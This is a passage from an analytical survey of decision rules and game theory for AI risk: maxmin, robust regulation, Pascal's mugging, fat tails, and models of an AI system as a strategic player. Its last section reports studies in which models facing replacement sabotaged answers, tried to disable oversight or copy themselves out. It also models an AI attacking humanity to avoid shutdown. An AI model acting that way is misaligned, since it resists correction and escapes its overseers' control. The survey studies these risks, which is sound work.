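Maxmin is harder to apply if the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe. In the running example, a mutual pause carries no risk of catastrophe. If a pause could backfire, as the ban does in Grossi's example, and end with a 25% chance of catastrophe, its worst expected payoff would be −2.25, below the −2 from building, so a maxmin player would build. Maxmin therefore favours restraint only if restraint has the better worst case, and people who disagree about AI can each describe a worst case that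 supports their side.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, do not treat a permanent halt as safe, and call it "a different kind of tragedy". In their model, a company develops a technology that may be beneficial or harmful and privately learns about it along the way. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything at all, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. In related models by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) and Gans (2024), everyone sees the same evidence instead.

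The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on research, and a hard limit on how far development may go. The fee is the most the company would pay if it expected to learn nothing, so it will still pay if it expects to learn something. Because further research isn't taxed, the company has good reason to stop if it discovers that the technology is dangerous. The regulator would also want it to stop, since the model assumes that the company always wants at least as much development as the regulator does.

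The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*. In the running example, suppose the company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 9, while the regulator counts the harm to everyone and puts it at 99. Several years without an accident lower the company's estimate of q to 5%. The company continues because its threshold is 10%, but a regulator with the same estimate would stop because its threshold is 1%. Under a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research, the worst case is that each step without an accident reassures the company just enough to take the next. The regulator's losses can then grow without bound. This is most likely when harm comes in rare, extreme events, because their absence is only weak evidence of safety.

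If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit only as its own beliefs change, and should not relax it because a company has grown more confident. This advice is useful for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up.

The model still needs an initial estimate. The regulator and the company start with the same single probability that the technology is harmful, and their ignorance is only about what the company will learn later. The model also has one company and no foreign rival, so it doesn't show what a regulator should do if a limit at home lets another country win.

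Tan uses this kind of uncertainty to argue for deterring deployment without a safety certificate. A country about to deploy can't reliably tell whether a failure would be limited or existential, because both kinds of failure would come from the same misalignment. Deterring uncertified deployment would therefore make both less likely. This argument is plausible, but the penalty has to be large enough to change the country's decision.

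### Cautious players facing a rival

If the rival builds, a player's expected payoff is −9q from building and −1 − 8q from pausing. As q rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the payoff from building falls from −0.18 to −2.7, and the payoff from pausing falls from −1.16 to −3.4. Building is better at every value of q, so the player builds under maxmin expected utility, Hurwicz's rule or minimax regret. Wald's older version of maxmin gives a tie, because the worst outcome of either choice is a catastrophe. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. Building is objectively rational when the rival builds, but pausing when the rival pauses is only subjectively rational.

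*Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players* explains that ordinary definitions of equilibrium assume players maximise expected utility, so theorists have had to redefine equilibrium for players who dislike ambiguity. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a version in which players know only the set of possible payoffs. In equilibrium, each player's strategy has the best worst-case payoff given the others' strategies. In the running example, both players then act as if q were 0.30.

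| | Pause | Build |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −3.4, −2 |
| **Build** | −2, −3.4 | −2.7, −2.7 |

This is a coordination game. Two players whose best estimate of q is only 5% would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they maximised expected utility. Caution therefore makes a mutual pause possible, but doesn't guarantee one. Both players have to be cautious, because one player who acts only on its 5% estimate is enough to start a race. *Distributionally Robust Games* (2017) develops a related approach and acknowledges that choosing the set of possibilities is still an important part of the modelling.

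Adding another model to that set can change the game again. For example, a player may be unable to rule out the earlier variant in which both systems can fail independently. With q at 0.30, the chance that at least one fails is 51%, so building against a builder is worth −4.59, compared with −3.4 for pausing. A maxmin player who considers both models therefore pauses even if its rival builds, and two such players are in a harmony game. Pausing is also narrowly better under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 0.98 compared with 1.19 for building.

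Doubt about the rival has the opposite effect. In the original model, with q at 0.30, pausing is better if the rival's chance of pausing is above 26%. Suppose a player's best guess of that chance is 60%, but it can't rule out a figure as low as 20%. At 60%, pausing is worth −1.36 and building −2.28. At 20%, pausing is worth −2.72 and building −2.56. A maxmin player therefore builds, although it thinks the rival will probably pause. Inspections that raised the lowest credible figure from 20% to 30% would change its decision.

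*Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1993) defines an equilibrium for players with this sort of doubt. Unlike players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, they guard against having wrongly predicted what the other will do. Dow and Werlang show that such equilibria exist for any degree of doubt, and that players may choose the safe option even when ordinary reasoning about a rational opponent would rule it out.

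They also examine a prisoner's dilemma played exactly twice. The usual argument is that both players will race in the last round, so neither can gain by showing restraint in the first. That argument holds only if each player is certain of what the other will do later. Uncertainty can therefore support cooperation in a repeated game, although it makes cooperation harder in the one-off game above.

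A third party can also create ambiguity deliberately. *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2019) describes a large country that wants two small ones to make peace. Under a peace agreement, one small country gets 5 and the other 4. If talks fail, the large country can punish one of them, which gets 0 while the other gets 10. The two small countries therefore get 9 in total from peace and 10 from failure, so whatever odds of punishment the large country announces, at least one of them expects to do better if talks fail. If the large country keeps the odds obscure, each small country may fear that it is the likely target, and both prefer peace if they dislike ambiguity enough.

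The example shows that ambiguity can encourage restraint, but modellers should be careful about using it to explain what players do. Hanany and colleagues show that if an observer assumes that players share the same beliefs but doesn't know what those beliefs are, ambiguity aversion can add possible equilibria but not remove any. If players may hold any beliefs, including different ones, ambiguity aversion doesn't change the set of possible equilibria. Someone watching two companies race therefore couldn't tell whether they dislike ambiguity or just disagree about the danger.

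### When new evidence overturns a plan

Rules that use a range can also lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose a player whose rival pauses is confident that q is 8%, so building is worth 0.2. Researchers then offer to test the system. The test has two equally likely results, but nobody knows which one is the bad sign. After either result, q could be anywhere from 0% to 16%, as long as its values after the two results average 8%.

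Before the test, the player plans to build regardless of the result, because that plan is worth 0.2 whichever way the result should be interpreted. After either result, q might be 16%, which would make building worth −0.6, so a maxmin player pauses. A player who foresaw this would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid seeing the result. This is awkward for a cautious rule, since companies already have evidence about their models that they can interpret in several ways.

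One remedy is to change how players learn. Hanany and colleagues use a milder form of ambiguity aversion, in which players consider every probability distribution they think possible but give more weight to the bad ones. Each player's strategy must remain the best one at every later stage, and Hanany and colleagues show that this amounts to updating beliefs by a generalised version of Bayes' rule. But the update then depends on what the players were planning to do, so two people who start with the same beliefs and see the same test result could draw different conclusions.

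### Plans for many futures

*Robust decision making* is a way of organising an analysis that grew out of work at RAND by Robert Lempert and colleagues. Analysts start with a proposed plan and run it through many possible futures, using different parameters and models. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, revise it, and repeat. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. People who disagree about q can take part, because nobody has to say how likely each future is.

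For the running example, the table gives each plan's regret in each future, measured against the better of building and pausing in that future.

| Plan | Rival pauses, q = 2% | Rival pauses, q = 30% | Rival builds, q = 2% | Rival builds, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 0.8 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| Pause, but build if the rival does | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building does badly if the danger is high and the rival would have paused. Pausing does badly mainly if the rival builds, which suggests changing the plan to "pause unless the rival builds" instead of refining the estimate of q. The revised plan never has higher regret than a plain pause, provided the player notices immediately that its rival is building and loses nothing by starting later. An analyst would therefore next test different detection delays.

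*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies, which set conditions for deploying more capable models. It argues that these policies can control decisions within one company but adapt poorly to events outside it. Under deep uncertainty, planning can stall because people can't agree on the assumptions, or produce an overconfident plan that fails if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Few proposals cover what companies and governments would do together in a crisis. A policy that assumes every safeguard will work has the same weakness as the plain pause in the table, because it includes no response if something goes wrong.

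Plans can also specify what evidence would change them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparing for a range of futures and tying changes of plan to observable events. Its examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios in which advanced AI is still a long way off.

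Agreeing on such triggers also makes people less likely to abandon their plans, because they have settled how to interpret the evidence before it arrives. Choosing 50% is still a judgement, but it concerns something people can measure. However, much of the evidence about the share of research that AI has automated is inside the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it private.

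## Small probabilities of enormous losses

Maxmin and the other rules for acting on a range of probabilities still depend on how high q might be. In another common argument, q is almost irrelevant because a catastrophe caused by AI would be so bad that even a small chance of one justifies precautions.

### The expected-loss argument

The argument has four premises:

- Building the most advanced AI has a chance of causing a catastrophe that is too high to ignore.
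- The loss would be vast.
- Precautions would lower the chance, and would cost less than the loss they prevent on average.
- People should take precautions that cost less than the loss they prevent on average.

Suppose a research programme would lower the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. On average it would save 8,000 lives, so it would be worth a great deal of money. Its value depends on how much it lowers the chance, not on how high the chance was to begin with.

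In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) sums up the first two premises: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100.

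For AI that could wipe out humanity, Price suggests a stricter standard based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. A limit based strictly on expected deaths would be much lower. If an airliner carries 200 people, killing 8 billion means 40 million times as many deaths, so the limit would be about one in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that a new technology was that safe.

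Price concludes that dismissing the danger requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously. Emergency room doctors similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent person. The burden of proof therefore depends on which mistake is worse. This reasoning clearly favours research into AI risk, which is cheap, but it doesn't settle whether to ban a technology that might be very valuable.

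In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026), also a philosopher, makes a deliberately minimal case. Chappell argues that superintelligent AI will arrive eventually, with at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Slower progress could also gradually take control away from people. Since nobody should neglect a credible near-term risk of this kind, Chappell concludes that research and precautions are urgently needed, but leaves open what the precautions should be.

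The 1% in this argument is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in the next five years, whereas q is the chance of catastrophe if somebody does. If q is 5%, the chance of both is only one in 2,000. That risk may justify research, but Chappell's argument doesn't show that it justifies a pause.

One reader replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because existing systems can't identify the abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress than in an arbitrary one. AI's faster progress since the summer of 2026 has strengthened that answer. The reader also objected that companies and governments already take the risk seriously, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. If the second objection is right,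 the third premise fails for such research, although other precautions might still work.

### What a larger loss does to the threshold

In the running example, the threshold for a player whose rival pauses is W/(W + D). The table applies this threshold to the AI experts' median of 3%, the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and a much lower figure.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Threshold (q\*) | q = 3% | q = 0.38% | q = 0.001% |
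|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9W | 10% | Build | Build | Build |
| 99W | 1% | Pause | Build | Build |
| 1,000,000W | About one in a million | Pause | Pause | Pause |

The figure in the last row is plausible. If the deaths of everyone alive are 99 times as bad as winning is good, counting ten thousand times as many future people as are alive today raises D to about a million W.

When D is a million W, even a study that lowered the estimate of q from 3% to 0.001% would not change the answer. As D grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, so evidence about q stops mattering unless it proves that a catastrophe is impossible.

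### Whether an estimate can be low enough

A company could respond by arguing that q is below one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that is so hard to establish. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

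P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. In the running example, if D is a million times W, this total is just enough to make pausing the better choice.

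The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because the underlying theory is wrong, the model leaves out something important, or somebody makes an arithmetic mistake.

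In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Calculations reassured them, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that the heated air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They added that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

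They were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bomb, made the kind of mistake that could have undermined such a calculation. They left the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, out of their model, and their Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

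Particle colliders later raised similar fears, including that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the entire Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated.

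The safety case turned out to have a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but until the flaw was found, nobody could have known that correcting it would not reveal a greater danger.

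The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe, each of which would still apply if the previous ones failed. Black holes should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the charged black holes that cosmic rays create would already have been a danger. If that was also wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

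Ord and colleagues praised this approach but thought the case was still incomplete. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. Because a disaster would kill everyone, the probability of one if the case is flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake could matter far more than a figure that small.

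The weakness of this method is that it relies on a guess about the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed. Someone who thinks the danger would still be one in a billion in that case has no reason to raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that their argument could be wrong, but show that this possibility changes little. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

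The possibility of flawed reasoning changes ordinary estimates of AI risk much less. Suppose the superforecasters' reasoning has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 3%. Their estimate then rises from 0.38% to 0.64%, still well below the threshold when D is 9W. The same adjustment lowers very high estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging

An argument that works for any probability above zero can also justify absurd choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the best-known example *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue of that name, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. It holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion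 chance that the mugger can and will do this. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more. Yudkowsky's original version, described in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, is closer to the argument about AI, because the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

One way to resist the mugger is to find larger promises less believable. Bostrom's Pascal sees perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres from the mugger, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much. If doubling a promise always at least halves its probability, a bigger promise never makes the deal better. Chappell is inclined to treat muggings this way but finds the astronomical stakes of human extinction much more credible. This distinction is fair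 for the 8 billion people alive today, because that number wasn't invented to support an argument, but it is weaker for the number of people who might live in the future.

Price replies that the comparison doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger. Someone who considers all such estimates baseless won't accept this reply. Price answers that safety decisions often depend on rough and disputed probabilities, and that there is no alternative to relying on them when doing nothing is also a choice.

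The reply works well for a government or a leading AI company, whose decisions might change the chance of catastrophe by whole percentage points, but less well for an individual whose donation might change it by one in a trillion. The EA Forum article compares such individual efforts with voting, which people don't usually regard as a mugging. But *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* extends this reasoning to a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint of beer, relying on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

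### The price of ignoring tiny chances

The obvious way to avoid the mugging is to reject *fanaticism*, the view that for any sure gain, a tiny chance of some large enough gain is better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for losses, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. A government that held this view would accept any definite loss to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one.

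Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. The person accepts, and keeps accepting similar offers, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

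Each exchange looks like an excellent deal, but making all of them looks foolish. A theory is *reckless* (Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical) if it implies that the whole series is worth making. A theory is *timid* if it implies that, at some point, a slightly lower chance of a prize is not worth accepting, however much larger the prize becomes. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

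A person can be timid by putting a ceiling on how good things can get. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life come very close to that ceiling, and the person must choose between two bets on a coin flip. The first gives ten billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because of the ceiling, the years beyond ten billion add almost no value, so the person chooses the first bet to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

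A ceiling on total value also makes the value of helping people today depend on how well life went in distant galaxies, because past happiness may already have brought the world close to the ceiling. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

Another form of timidity is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. A 3% chance of catastrophe over ten years is less than one in 100,000 on any given day, so a government that ignored chances below one in 100,000 could ignore the danger every day. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ignores only the most extreme outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. But a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the cut-off is then no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one life.

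Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than these consequences, and doubts that people's dislike of it is good evidence against it, because people judge small probabilities poorly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that fully rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse.

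Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person prefers any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Such a person may also value a gamble more than any prize it could yield. For example, a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on has an infinite expected value, although every possible prize is finite.

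Governments don't need to settle this dispute before deciding what to do about AI. A government that ignored outcomes with a total probability below one in 100,000 would dismiss Pascal's mugger but still take a 0.38% chance of catastrophe seriously. Putting an upper limit on D would also keep evidence relevant. If D can't exceed 999W, for example, the threshold never falls below 0.1%, and people can still disagree about whether q is higher than that.

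### When the expected loss has no limit

Climate economists have had a similar dispute, with more explicit mathematics. Weitzman's (2009) *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* introduced the *dismal theorem*, which gives conditions under which the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. One condition is that the probability distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme.

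Weitzman argued that ignorance itself produces fat tails, because past observations provide little evidence about events far outside the range of experience. Using 22 climate studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He described these figures as "unbelievably crude".

Economists commonly assume that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then finite only if catastrophes become less likely faster than they become worse. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simplified version in which the probability of ending up near a very low consumption level c is proportional to cᵏ, and the harm is proportional to c¹⁻ᵅ. A lower k means a fatter tail, and a higher α means a stronger aversion to risk.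 The expected loss is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α.

The table uses two pairs of values from Nordhaus. It shows how the expected loss, in arbitrary units, changes as the calculation includes worse outcomes.

| Lowest consumption included, as a share of today's | Expected loss if k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 | Expected loss if k = 1 and α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 198 |
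| 0.0001% | 1.00 | 1,998 |

Something similar happens in the running example if the players don't know D. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that D is 10W, a 1/4 chance that it is 100W, a 1/8 chance that it is 1,000W, and so on. These possibilities add 5W, 25W and 125W to the average, and each later one adds more than the last. The average is therefore infinite and the threshold is zero, even though there is a 1/2 chance that D is only 10W.

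Weitzman keeps the result finite by adding a parameter for how much society would give up to avoid the end of civilisation. The best policy then depends heavily on this parameter, which is about as hard to measure as D.

Nordhaus objects that the theorem requires implausible preferences. A society with the preferences Weitzman assumes would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact was one in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove, so Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also argues that evidence from ancient climates limits how much warming is possible, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach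 than to its particular form.

Nordhaus's evidence doesn't help estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction, because there is no ancient record of superintelligence and humanity survived every past economic collapse. His objection about preferences still applies, because it concerns how to value extinction.

Nordhaus also points out that policymakers may still be able to find the best policy when the expected loss is infinite. He imagines officials deciding how far buildings should be from an earthquake fault. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include rarer and rarer ones. They can stop adding rarer earthquakes if the safe distance stays near 100 metres, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

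In the running example, with q at 3%, a player whose rival pauses should pause rather than build once D is above about 32W, and considering even worse catastrophes doesn't change that choice. But the amount worth spending on safety research could keep rising with D, so a government setting a research budget might still face Weitzman's problem.

### Catastrophes on both sides

The expected-loss argument must also account for the possibility that a precaution, such as a pause in AI development, could cause a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. With AI, there is no reason to expect the risk of taking a precaution to equal the risk of not taking it.

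Let r be the chance that a pause by both players leads to an equally bad catastrophe, such as a pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented. A player whose rival pauses should then pause only if (q − r)D is greater than (1 − q)W. If q is 3% and r is 2%, D must exceed 97W. If r is 4%, building is better however large D is, and a larger D strengthens the case for building. As with the saviour premium, the decision then depends on which choice is less likely to lead to a catastrophe.

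Some writers think particular precautions would do harm. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett hesitates to call for more AI regulation because he expects society to regulate AI too heavily, as he thinks it usually does with technology. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that AI could destroy humanity but argue that safety measures may make matters worse by allowing systems to become more powerful before they eventually fail. That would follow if failure is inevitable and more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, but safety research may be able to prevent the failure altogether.

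Losing the race could also be a catastrophe, for example if it meant permanent rule by a hostile power. In the running example, the loser loses only W. If D is a million W and q is 5%, a player should pause if it sees more than about a one-in-50,000 chance that its rival will pause too. If losing is instead as bad as extinction, the player should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will pause. Making both losses a thousand times larger would barely change that figure, but raising q to 20% would lower it to 67%.

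## Games in which the AI system is a player

In the games described so far, the players are people, companies or governments that build or regulate AI. Some researchers instead treat an advanced AI system as a player with its own choices and payoffs. In these models, a catastrophe results from a player's decision rather than from an accident with probability q. The quantities nobody can measure are the system's payoffs and its probability of winning a conflict.

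### What a system needs to be a player

A payoff table makes sense for an AI system only if the system has fairly stable preferences, enough foresight to consider how others will respond, and goals that a modeller can turn into payoffs. The system doesn't have to be conscious. Salib and Goldstein set similar conditions in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their model covers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are moderately powerful. It excludes weak systems because people can switch them off, and overwhelmingly strong ones because people pose no threat to them.

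There was already good evidence of foresight in AI systems by early 2025, when Salib and Goldstein were writing. The AI system CICERO played the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average skilled human, partly by forming alliances and then breaking them. In two studies, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models put subtle mistakes in their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves to other servers.

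These tests are weaker evidence of stable preferences, because a model that protects a goal in one test might drop it under different instructions. Writing down the payoffs is even harder. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to collect apples in a simple game where shields protected it from monsters. When they removed the monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless. Someone who had watched only the training would have written down the wrong payoffs.

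Salib and Goldstein say that nobody knows how to check what goals an AI system has. They use this to argue that its goals will probably conflict with people's, but it also means that nobody can fill in the system's payoffs with confidence. They answer that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. That helps, but putting the system's payoffs in order still requires assumptions about what it wants.

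### Why conflict is the default in their model

Humanity and the AI system each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Humanity attacks by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI system attacks by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. Either side, if it attacks, uses full force, because a weaker attack would invite retaliation.

| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
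|---|---|---|
| **People ignore AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **People attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein blame the law for much of the problem. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, and a company will want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The police and the courts would take the company's side. A system that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and the threat of punishment won't deter it, since it already expects an outcome as bad as any punishment.

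The result holds only if attacking alone is worth more than peace. If a lone attacker could expect only 2,900, because the attack might fail or destroy much of what the attacker wanted, the game in the table would be a coordination game. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the most familiar model and the hardest to escape. That is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but it doesn't show that conflict is the default in the real world.

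### How rights are meant to change the game

One remedy would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted, while still letting people make them work mostly for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI system with this right gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while people get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side gains by changing its choice. This works only if the system gets more than 1,000 and people get more than 3,000, which requires more than 4,000 to divide. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could prevent conflict. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because respecting it leaves them with less.

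Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

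Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. The amount of trust that peace requires depends on the total value of trade.

| Value of trade to each side | Trade is better if the chance that the other side is peaceful is above |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would be voluntarily giving up profits, which would be evidence that they intended to keep trading.

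The figure of 1,667 trades also assumes that future trades are worth as much as present ones. If each trade is instead worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value. Discounting can therefore make any number of trades insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say it would only increase the number needed. If the first trade is worth 3, the total exceeds 5,000 only if the fraction is below 0.06%. This allows a discount rate of up to about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% with one a week. Any chance that trade will end has the same effect as discounting.

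Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of *comparative advantage* to answer the objection that trade might end because people had nothing left to sell. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 and spend that half hour earning $500. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers so that it could use its own capacity for more valuable work.

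Trade can keep the peace between an AI system and people if the system lacks something people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it lacks energy, which people need to survive, it might do better without them. Trade seems to reduce conflict between people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this result may not apply to an AI system, which could copy itself and doesn't need food.

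### Who the players are

The model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend grouping the AI systems by pointing out that many copies of one system, with the same goals and the ability to coordinate, might act as a single decision-maker. Grouping all people is harder to defend because, by their own argument, a company that shuts down a system gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

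In 2025 a writer on an online forum varied who faces the AI system in the model and how much the two sides depend on each other.

| Who faces the AI system | AI's payoff from a lone attack | AI's payoff from peace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, in the original model | 5,000 | 3,000 | Conflict |
| Humanity, with moderate economic ties | 4,000 | 3,500 | Conflict |
| Humanity, with deep economic ties | 3,000 | 4,000 | Peace or conflict |
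| The company that built it, early on | 1,500 | 4,000 | Peace or conflict |
| The same company, later | 5,000 | 4,000 | Conflict |
| A government that relies on it for security | 1,800 | 3,500 | Peace or conflict |

In the last five games, the human side would keep the peace if it expected the AI system to do the same. Peace is possible only where the system would lose more than it gained by attacking while the human side kept the peace, usually because it still needs people to run power stations and repair hardware. The writer chose the payoffs to illustrate this, so they are not evidence of how dependent a real system would be. The games do show that it matters how much a system depends on people, which may change as robots take over physical work.

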